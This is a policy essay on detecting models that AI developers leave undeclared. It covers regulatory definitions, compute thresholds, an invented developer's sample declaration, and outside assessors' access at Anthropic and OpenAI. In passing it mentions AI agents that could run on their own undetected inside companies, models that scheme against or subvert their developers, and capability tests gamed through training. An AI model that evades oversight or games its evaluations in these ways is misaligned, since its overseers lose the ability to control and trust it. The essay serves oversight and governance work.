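Charnock and colleagues sort their questions into four categories. On capabilities, they would ask how internal models relate to public ones, how their abilities differ, and what share of the computing used to run models internally goes to the internal models. On usage, they would ask what the models do, how long they work without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The safety questions cover monitoring, attempts to defeat it, and tests for unintended goals. The governance questions include forbidden uses and the number and seniority of staff with access.

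One proposal would have developers report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. The public would get a summary, and regulators and trusted assessors would get the sensitive details.

They also considered asking how many internal deployments are active at once, but gave this a lower priority. That is reasonable for judging danger, since fifty near-copies of a weak model may matter less than one strong model. But the number is valuable for detecting omissions, because an overseer can compare it with what staff say and with the company's records. Charnock and colleagues expect much of the cost to come from setting up the reporting, including building an inventory of internal models. A developer that has built one could give it to a regulator at little extra cost.

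*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes a single risk report that would meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU. Whenever a developer began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would write a report arguing that the model was safe to use. For Mythos Preview, the report would have been due around 24 February 2026, when staff began using the early version. Under a quarterly schedule, the report could have come up to three months later.

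But they say the report can generally concentrate on the most capable or highest-risk internal model. This saves work, and that model probably does pose most of the danger, but the overseer has to trust the developer to identify it. Charnock and colleagues would at least have developers report new uses of AI on sensitive tasks, even when the developers think an earlier safety argument covers them.

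### A one-page model declaration

To find omissions, an overseer needs a developer's entries to refer to one another. Each model should point to the training run that produced it, each run to a computing site, and each internal use to a model. The overseer can then spot a run with no listed model, or a site with far more chips than its listed work needs.

The example below uses an invented developer, Larkfield AI. Its chips perform 10^15 FLOP a second at full speed and average half that during training. A chip-day is one chip available for one day.

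**Larkfield AI and its subsidiaries, 1 July to 30 September 2026**

| Model | Made in run | Description | Released | Safeguards | Checkpoints kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 Wren | R0, in 2025 | Main product | January 2026 | Full | 1 |
| M2 Heron base | R1 | Heron after the first phase of training | No | None | 14 |
| M3 Heron | R2 | Next product | Planned for November | Full | 3 |
| M4 Heron helpful-only | R2 | Variant for safety tests | No | None | 1 |
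| M5 Plover | R3 | Mathematics experiment, abandoned | No | None | 2 |

| Run | Dates | Site | Started from | Chip-days | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1 July to 18 September | S1 | Nothing | 2,400,000 | 1.04 × 10^26 |
| R2 | 19 to 24 September | S1 | M2 | 60,000 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| R3 | 1 to 20 August | S2 | Nothing | 80,000 | 3.5 × 10^24 |

| Internal use | Model | Staff with access | Longest work without a human | Human review |
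|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 Office and coding help | M1 | 900 | 1 hour | All code before release |
| U2 Writing code for training runs | M3 | 60 | 8 hours | 70% of changes |
| U3 Safety testing | M4 | 12 | None | Every session |

| Site | Chips | Chip-days available | Training runs | Customers and internal use | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 Ohio, owned | 40,000 | 3,680,000 | 2,460,000 | 742,000 | 478,000 |
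| S2 Norway, rented from 1 August | 5,000 | 305,000 | 80,000 | 0 | 225,000 |

*Withheld from this declaration, and on what legal ground: nothing. The chief executive and the head of computing certify that it lists every model the company holds, every run above 10^24 FLOP, every internal use and every computing site.*

Even if all of this is true, an overseer should ask about Norway, where Larkfield used only about a quarter of the capacity it rented. The remaining 225,000 chip-days are far too few to train another Heron, but R2 produced two variants with 60,000. The company may have rented the chips early and left most of them idle. If so, the provider's records should show it. The remainder in Ohio is larger, but it is only 13 per cent of the site's capacity, and repairs and idle time might explain it.

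The form also covers Plover, which current law probably would not, because Plover's 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP is below both the Californian and the European thresholds.

Developers can fairly object that such a page would be useful to a thief or a rival, because it shows which models have no safeguards and which sites the company uses. Confidential filing solves this only if the regulator protects the page about as well as the company protects its model weights.

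A dishonest company could also leave out entries without making the page inconsistent. If Larkfield left out Plover, R3 and the Norwegian site together, the remaining entries would still agree with each other. To notice the gap, an overseer would need a record that Larkfield didn't write, such as the Norwegian provider's invoices.

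## Writing definitions that cannot be used to leave models out

Under current law, the invented developer Larkfield could leave its Plover model undeclared without lying, because training it took less computing power than the threshold for declaration. When a rule's wording exempts a model, the developer can omit it and the overseer has no violation to pursue.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the EU's rules, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, and finds three gaps in all four. First, their scope is unclear, so a developer can argue that they don't cover a model that only its own staff use. Second, the rules require assessments at set points, although an internal model can change every day. Third, regulators can't find out for themselves which internal models exist.

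The last gap makes the others harder to close, because a regulator needs to know a model's size and use to show that a law covers it, but often can't demand those facts until it has done so. The Senate bill would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and weights from any covered developer, but its ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could run a powerful internal model for years in breach of the bill, and that only a whistleblower or an eventual release would reveal it.

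### Adding up the stages of training

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, then uses another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Each stage is under California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but their total of 1.2 × 10^26 is over it.

California's SB 53 closed this gap by counting compute from the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. New York adopted nearly the same words in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the same rule in Illinois. The EU also adds the stages together, and the base run alone is eight times its threshold of 10^25.

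SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would probably have missed this model. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill covered a fine-tuned model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but only if the developer started from a model that was already covered. The second stage here uses enough compute, but the base model is too small to be covered, so neither part of the definition clearly applies.

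SB 53 still has a gap if two companies share the training. It defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model and who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If one company trains the base model and a sister company does the reinforcement learning, the result can be a frontier model even though neither company has passed the threshold alone. SB 53 combines the revenues of affiliated companies, but its definitions don't combine their computing power. A court might well treat the sister companies as one developer, especially if a parent company directed both.

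Without the awkward wording, a start-up that spent a weekend adjusting a huge public model would inherit the original developer's FLOP count and be classed as a frontier developer itself. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that its first chamber passed, defines a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert. That definition should cover the sister companies but not the start-up.

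Applying any FLOP threshold also depends on an estimate. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let a developer estimate FLOP by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed achieved. The estimate has to be accurate to within 30 per cent, in the developer's best judgement. A developer that honestly estimates 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP therefore has no reason to notify the Commission, even if the true figure is 1.26 × 10^25.

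Larkfield assumed that its chips ran at 50 per cent of peak speed, which puts the two stages of its Heron model at 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP. At 45 per cent, Heron would fall below California's threshold even if Larkfield reported every chip. An overseer should therefore ask for the chip-days and the measured utilisation as well as the total. The Commission wants a description of the method with each notification, but a developer whose estimate falls below the threshold sends no notification.

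### Distilled models

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "parent". The student can gain much of the parent's ability with a fraction of the computing power.

Suppose the parent took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The developer uses 2 × 10^24 to generate text with it and 5 × 10^24 to train a student on that text. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer must count the generation if the text is not public, including any samples it threw away, but doesn't have to count the parent's training. The student's total is therefore 7 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold. If the parent is on the EU market, the Commission should already know about it. If the developer keeps the parent for its own staff, the Commission may not know about either model.

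The guidelines also support the opposite reading, that a student is the same model as its parent. They list distillation among the techniques a company may use while developing a single model, and they treat nearly everything the company does after the main training run as work on that same model. The company's duties for the parent would then cover the student too. It isn't clear which reading would apply to a student that had a large training run of its own.

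Under an early New York State Senate text of the bill, any model distilled from a frontier model was itself a frontier model. By the time the legislature passed the bill in 2025, the rule covered only distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, according to the National Law Review. That was a sensible compromise because it spared students and small firms that distil models cheaply. The March 2026 amendment removed distillation from the definition.

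### When a changed model becomes a new one

The Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large first training run, and it treats any later version made by the developer, or by someone else on its behalf, as the same model. A developer therefore can't restart the count by renaming the model, but it also doesn't have to submit a new notification when it makes a helpful-only variant or a much stronger checkpoint.

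The rule is different for companies that modify somebody else's model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that such a company becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The 4 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning in the earlier example is half the compute of the base run, so an unrelated company that did this work would have made a new model, even though the original developer would not have.

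The broad definition suits safety duties, which should continue to apply as a model changes, but not an inventory, where the overseer wants to see each variant.

California and New York require a new public report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a model, and each developer describes in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. Kwon and Casper give the example of an internal model that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, although no single change was large enough to report. A rule could prevent this by requiring the developer to compare the current model with the version it last declared.

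### Internal use and research

SB 53 requires developers to explain how they review risks before they release a frontier model or "use it extensively internally". New York's law uses the same phrase, and neither law defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper note that it could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it or how heavily the company relies on it.

At Larkfield, 60 people use Heron to write code for training runs, and Heron works for up to eight hours without a human. Larkfield could claim that this use isn't extensive, since 900 people use its main product. If Larkfield then carries out no risk assessment, it can leave Heron out of its quarterly summary.

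A numerical limit would leave less room for argument. Kwon and Casper suggest one based on the total computing used to run a model, though they warn that it might not track risk. They also suggest looking at what the model does, such as whether it has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. Heron's access to sensitive infrastructure would qualify it, however few people used it. But the overseer learns what a model does mainly from the developer.

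Research exemptions raise a harder problem because a model that writes training code for its successor is both doing research and in everyday use, so a company can choose whichever description suits the company. An early version of New York's law counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except where that use was reasonably necessary to train, develop or evaluate the model. The law now counts only release to third parties as deployment.

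The EU's definition leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. Kwon and Casper think most internally deployed models are covered anyway. They rely on a recital, an explanatory passage in the Act, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Nobody has tested this argument in court. The Commission's guidelines quote a definition of supply "in the course of a commercial activity", which doesn't easily describe a tool that never leaves the company. A developer that used the model only at its Californian headquarters could also object that the use took place outside the EU.

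Lawmakers could avoid much of this dispute by exempting research from the expensive duties, such as safety testing, while keeping research models on the list, since an entry takes a few minutes to write. But a university laboratory should not have to list every experiment, so New York's exemption for accredited universities seems reasonable.

### Revenue tests

The heaviest duties in California, New York and Illinois apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts toward that threshold, so a company can't avoid these duties by booking its sales through a subsidiary.

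A company with plenty of investors and no customers can stay below a revenue threshold, however. Under SB 53, a start-up that raised $2 billion, trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and used it only internally would have to report critical safety incidents, but would not have to publish a safety framework or send summaries of the risks from internal use. A company whose revenue passed $500 million in February 2027 would not become a large developer until January 2028.

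New York's original law used spending instead. It applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, so it would have covered the start-up. Spending is a better sign of what a company can build, though it is harder for outsiders to check than revenue.

California narrowed its bill shortly before passing it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a developer. By contrast, the European Commission can adjust the EU's thresholds, and New York's new office has broad power to make rules.

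| | EU | California | New York, original law | New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million of computing | 10^26 FLOP |
| Later training by the developer | Counts | Counts | No explicit rule | Counts |
| Distilled model | Parent's training doesn't count | No explicit rule | Covered above $5 million of computing, if the parent was covered | No explicit rule |
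| Size of company | No revenue test for the threshold | Revenue over $500 million for the heaviest duties | Spending on computing | Revenue over $500 million for the heaviest duties |

### Computing power as a weakening guide

Lawmakers chose training compute because developers can estimate it before a run begins and because, for years, models trained with more of it were usually better. The research group Epoch AI concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 probably broke this pattern. It beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding, although OpenAI very likely used less compute in GPT-5's final training run.

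Developers used to spend about 100 times more on the first phase of training than on later ones. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to gain much more performance from the later phases. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that a developer could then spend a tenth as much on the first phase and get the same performance. In its example, the developer spends $20 million on the first phase instead of $200 million, and still spends $2 million on later training.

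If the same ratio held for FLOP, a developer that once needed 2 × 10^26 FLOP could build an equally capable model with about 2.2 × 10^25. That is less than a quarter of California's threshold but still above the EU's.

Epoch AI doesn't expect the decline to last. It argued that the computing power used in later training was growing too fast to stay small for much more than a year, and that GPT-6 would probably use more computing power than GPT-4.5. The general link between computing power and capability may well hold, but an overseer looking for omitted models has to worry about the exceptions.

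Over time, a fixed threshold will also catch more models that don't matter much. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful now. Many of those will be well behind the best models at the time.

A definition can also be based on what models can do, but capability works best as a second trigger alongside compute. The EU already uses capability in part, since the Commission can designate a model whose capabilities match those of the most advanced ones, whatever its FLOP count. But somebody has to test the model first, and a developer can test it half-heartedly or, as Kwon and Casper warn, train it with the test in mind. The Commission also can't designate a model it doesn't know about, and capability becomes known only during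 or after training.

### Rules against deliberate avoidance

Financial regulators have dealt with this kind of problem for decades. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. A customer who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday stays below the threshold both times. Banks must add together transactions that they know one person made on the same day, but that rule wouldn't catch this customer. Federal law therefore also makes it a crime to split deposits to avoid the report, even if the customer earned the money legally.

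Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the antitrust authorities and wait before completing it. Under the federal rules, the authorities disregard any transaction or device used to avoid giving notice and look at the substance of the deal. When Canon bought Toshiba's medical equipment business in 2016, a newly created company briefly held the voting shares. The authorities alleged that this was done to avoid the notification rules, and in 2019 Canon and Toshiba agreed to pay $2.5 million each to settle.

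A similar clause for AI would disregard any division of training between runs, dates or companies that a developer made to stay below a threshold. It would back up the counting rules when a developer found a way around them that the drafters had not foreseen. SB 53's definitions contain no such clause.

A rule against splitting or stopping training runs to stay below a compute threshold would also put some honest developers under suspicion. A laboratory might stop a run at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the threshold, because its money ran out. Under the rules against splitting cash deposits to avoid reports, the Internal Revenue Service seized the bank accounts of small businesses that had made frequent small deposits but had committed no other offence, and in 2014 it announced that it would largely stop. The merger rule is a better model for AI because it mainly requires the company to file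 the notice it avoided. Neither kind of rule does much good until an overseer discovers the split, and a developer's training plans are the most likely evidence of why it happened.

### What the remedies would cost

A developer that trained a model itself can add up the computing used in each stage with almost no effort, because it already has the records. A developer that starts from someone else's model may not know how much computing went into it, which is another reason to count only the computing done by the developer and its partners.

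Entity-based duties would apply to the company instead of to each model. Once a company qualified, it would have to list all its models above a low minimum size, and arguments over distillation, research and new versions would affect only what it had to do about each one. Small developers would be exempt, which is a weakness when one of them has an unusually good model. New York's registration requirement is a partial step towards entity-based duties.

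Requiring developers to report near misses, meaning runs that end somewhat below the threshold, would help with companies that fall just outside the definition. If developers had to send a one-line report of any run above 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the base run of 8 × 10^25 in the earlier example would appear on the overseer's list, and the overseer could ask what training followed. Ten thousand of the chips described earlier, running at half speed, would take about ten weeks to reach 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Few small developers or university groups have close to that much computing capacity.

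A definition that combined these remedies might read as follows:

*A company must list its models if it, its affiliates and anyone acting in concert with them have together trained any model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The list must include every general-purpose model they hold that took more than 10^24 FLOP, and every model distilled from one of these at a computing cost above $5 million. The count includes all stages of training and any private data generated for it. Use in research does not remove a model from the list. An arrangement made to keep a model off the list has no effect.*

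This would cover the split run, the sister companies and Plover. It would not cover a start-up that made small changes to a public model, because the start-up would count only its own training. The minimum of 10^24 FLOP would exclude most experiments inside large companies, since a thousand chips at half speed would need more than three weeks to reach it.

The definition would still not cover a company whose best model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train, unless lawmakers added the near-miss report. It would also count a model with an external filter and the same model with the filter switched off as one model, because removing the filter takes no training. The list would therefore also have to record each model's safeguards, as Larkfield's did.

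## How far today's outside assessors can vouch for completeness

A developer with a well-drafted definition knows which models to list, but someone still has to check that it listed them all. Most outsiders with access to AI companies are private assessors working by agreement with those companies. Their access improved a great deal in 2026, but none seems to have published a finding that a developer's list of models was complete.

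### What each assurance level could find

Brundage and colleagues define their four AI Assurance Levels by how long an audit lasts, what the auditors see and do, and which deceptions they could miss. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | What auditors see | Main methods | Cost | Could they find an undisclosed training run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Answers from several checkpoints or variants, with filters on or off; the company's written statements | Tests for dangerous abilities; interviews with key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 | No |
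| 2, moderate | Months | Some internals of key systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use | Repeating some of the company's own tests; interviews across departments | $1 million or more | No |
| 3, high | Several years | Every model in full, and any system, process or decision | Continuous monitoring of models and computing use | Several million dollars a year | Major runs, if the compute accounting is adequate |
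| 4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records from the computing infrastructure | Unannounced inspections; hardware checks; rewards for reporting unexplained compute | Several million dollars a year | Yes, including fairly small ones |

Level 2 auditors see training logs and records of how the company used its computing capacity, where a hidden run would leave a trace, but the company supplies those records. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to take claims about computing use largely on trust. Level 2 auditors also assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. That assumption is reasonable when looking for careless safety work, but it rules out deliberate concealment, which is what an overseer is looking for here.

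Level 3 depends on compute accounting, which means checking what the company's chips were doing against the uses it reports. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a level 3 auditor might conclude, for example, that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed threshold. The invented developer Larkfield used 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP to produce its variant without safeguards. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP, Larkfield could hide that run and the auditor's conclusion would still be true. Only level 4 aims to catch small hidden runs and copies of a model with the safeguards removed.

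In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 1 was already achievable and level 2 would be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might be achievable in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, in both cases only if large investments began soon.

### METR's pilot with four companies

Assessors have mostly tested one named model at a time. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations, 12 of which METR carried out in partnership with the developer. The other three, done without the developer's help, were limited to DeepSeek and Qwen models that anyone could download.

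When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it asked OpenAI to fill in an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. Written answers from the company being evaluated are typical level 1 evidence. They can clear up honest misunderstandings and put the company on record, but METR had to take them largely at face value.

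METR changed its approach in early 2026, piloting an assessment of whole companies instead of particular releases. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part between 16 February and 16 March. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge, and concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company supplied its most capable internal model or models, along with non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI.

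In the pilot, the companies decided which of their models were most capable, and METR's summary describes no test of whether they had a better one. Even an honest choice could have gone out of date partway through, since Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, eight days after the pilot started.

Any company could also leave the pilot without public notice until it had approved the non-public information METR wanted to publish. If METR had asked an awkward question about a missing model, the company could have left, and readers would not have learned of the question or that the company had taken part. METR acknowledges this problem, writing that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". On the scale above, the pilot was roughly level 1, with some level 2 information.

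### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next exercise examined a single company in more depth. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two or three full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

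The exercise revealed several unreleased models. METR's report refers to Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October, and to an older model called Unreleased 2022, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Few, if any, published assessments have come closer to listing the models a company has kept private.

But Anthropic supplied those names, and METR understood that the company used different ones internally. There are good reasons to keep real codenames out of a public report, but an assessor checking for completeness would need a key that matches the two sets of names. Someone who knows a model only as "Model 3" can't search the company's records for it or recognise it when an employee mentions it by its internal name.

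Another limit is that METR set out to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not to check whether Anthropic had disclosed every model. It found that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. A variant without safeguards, or an abandoned experiment, would hardly change that estimate, so METR could be right about the pace of progress while missing several models.

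Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, but not what the material was.

METR still seems willing to disagree with Anthropic despite being inside the company. Along with the main report, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic had shared a private version of its report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is good evidence that METR will dispute what a company declares. However, Anthropic had finished training Models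 3 and 4 by the time the review came out on 5 November, so an overseer reading it would have learned about an earlier set of models.

METR reviewed another part of the same risk report under much weaker terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, so they had no means of learning about a model that Anthropic had left out of it. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it didn't, and it made no redactions. METR published the two reviews within about two weeks of each other, so an overseer who hears that METR has reviewed a company needs to ask on what terms.

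### Access like an employee's

On 15 October Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing what they cover.

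Here the assessor has real freedom to choose what it sees. Anthropic's staff are allowed to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). An assessor who can look around internal systems and talk to staff might come across a model that nobody mentioned. That was very unlikely in the pilot, where the companies provided a fixed set of models and documents.

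METR's access, however, is limited to roughly what the risk assessment teams see. If Anthropic as a whole tried to hide a model from METR, it would also have to hide it from those teams or ask them to lie to people in the same office, which would be hard to sustain. But a small group that hid a project from the company's own safety staff would hide it from METR by the same means. Employee-level access therefore protects better against concealment by the whole company than by a small group within it, unless METR's team looks where the risk teams don't.

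Assessors still have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Model design probably matters least for completeness, because an assessor can establish that a model exists without knowing how it works. Privileged documents could matter more if a company's lawyers were closely involved in a sensitive project.

Anthropic is building three tiers of access for outside assessors, and only METR is in the top one. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where assessors carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. These assessors can comment on one chapter of a risk report but can say very little about what the company left out of the report.

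### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised that assessors would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On 16 November the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which all study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models, but it gave them narrower access than Altman had promised.

Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. It will examine four claims, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. To confirm that claim fully, Apollo would need to know every model OpenAI uses internally. For the first stage, OpenAI will give it "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints". Apollo could disprove the claim by finding that one of these models had tried to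 subvert its developers during internal use, but a clean result would cover only the models OpenAI had selected.

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in what the company describes as its largest reinforcement learning run so far. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can sample checkpoints, training records and monitoring alerts. This access should make it hard for OpenAI to hide a bad checkpoint from the middle of the run. It doesn't help with other runs, and METR has no apparent way to confirm that this run is the largest.

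Examining a whole training run is still a clear improvement on testing a finished model. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final checkpoint will not be enough to detect a model that schemes against its developer, and that outsiders should examine intermediate checkpoints, training data, reward signals and how the developer responded to warning signs. An overseer could also use those records to see where one model branched into several variants. Of everything OpenAI has agreed to provide, they are probably the most useful for finding omissions, though only within a run the company has already declared.

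The work of Goodfire and Transluce has less bearing on completeness. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and Transluce will look for weaknesses in OpenAI's alignment tests.

The assessors also can't see the company as an ordinary employee does. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who points out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Casual messages would be a good place to find projects missing from the official list. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo confirms it independently.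 OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance.

OpenAI says the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI describes its commitment as accepting independent assessments of its safety controls. An auditor could thoroughly assess those controls for every declared model without checking whether undeclared models exist.

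The outside assessors' work at Anthropic and OpenAI looks like level 2 on the scale, and parts of it go deeper. Level 3 requires the right to examine any system and independent compute accounting, and neither company has announced either.

### What assessors ask for and why developers hold back

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published in September. They want assessors to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff. They also want assessors to have no significant commercial ties to the company, direct communication with its board, and protection from retaliation. Finally, they want companies to use several assessment organisations and let them disclose where they disagree.

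Direct contact with the board would help if a faction were hiding a model from the company's own leaders. But none of the conditions specifically entitles an assessor to a full inventory of models or to records from outside the company. An assessor with all the access in the letter could probably compile an inventory if that were part of its task, but so far the published tasks have concerned how models behave and how fast they improve.

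Developers' main objection is that secrets will leak. Anthropic withholds the design of its models because assessors may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR keeps its team at Anthropic separate from its other staff for the same reason. The worry has some basis, since METR's *Updates* page records that attackers stole a key to some public models from METR in 2026 and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

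Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a further reason for the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing what was speeding up the company's research would show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

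These are good reasons not to publish details of training and computing, but weaker reasons not to show them to an assessor. Anthropic showed METR data on its training compute, so it evidently thinks the risk is manageable. An assessor could privately compare a company's total computing capacity with its declared runs and publish only whether the two matched.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because companies don't make structured claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. She is probably right about claims such as "this model will not try to escape control". But the claim that a list contains every model above a certain size is much simpler, and one undeclared model is enough to refute it. Completeness may therefore be one of the few things assessors could start auditing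 now, if companies gave them the records.

### Who picks and pays the assessor

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own assessors. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to have their pollution checked by private auditors they chose and paid. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results in 2013 in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

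The researchers studied 473 plants over two years. About half, chosen at random, kept the usual audit system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians measured the pollution again at a random sample of these plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended partly on how accurate their readings were.

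Under the usual system, auditors reported that about 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). Independent measurements showed that about 59 per cent did. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited went on to cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things together, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from no longer letting plants choose their auditors and how much from the repeat measurements.

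METR accepts no payment from AI companies, which removes one of the incentives that corrupted the Gujarat audits, but it still depends on the companies for access. In its account of the pilot, METR says that the need for good working relationships affected how it designed the exercise and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions. That is much milder than inventing pollution readings, but a company that can choose another assessor next year has some influence over this one, even without paying it. Brundage and colleagues would require payment from another source at level 3 and several independently selected audit teams at level 4.

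The Gujarat experiment improved the correctness of audits, but its lessons for completeness are limited. The auditors knew which chimneys to measure, and the technicians who checked their work measured the same ones, so even an honest auditor would have missed a chimney that the plant had kept off its plans.

Random assignment would also be harder to arrange for AI companies. Few organisations have the skills, and if they rotated between developers, more outsiders would learn each company's secrets. A regulator could instead appoint one team to each developer for several years and pay it from a levy on the industry. The team would learn where to look for undisclosed models, though it might grow close to the people it was checking.

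## Testing the list of models against the company's own records

An overseer can borrow the method financial auditors use to find debts that a company left out of its accounts. The auditors start from other records, such as payments, and trace each one back to the list of debts. They start from the list only to check that the debts on it are real.

US and Irish auditing standards include this rule. *AS 2315*, the audit-sampling standard of the PCAOB, which regulates company auditors in the US, gives the example of sampling shipping documents to find sales missing from the accounts. *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), from the Irish accounting regulator IAASA, uses the phrase "direction of testing".

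### The search for unrecorded debts

A company that hides a debt looks healthier than it is, but it usually has to pay the debt eventually, so an auditor checking accounts that end on 31 December looks at large payments made in the following weeks. If the company paid a supplier on 20 January for goods that arrived on 12 December, it owed the money at the end of the year, and the debt belongs in that year's accounts.

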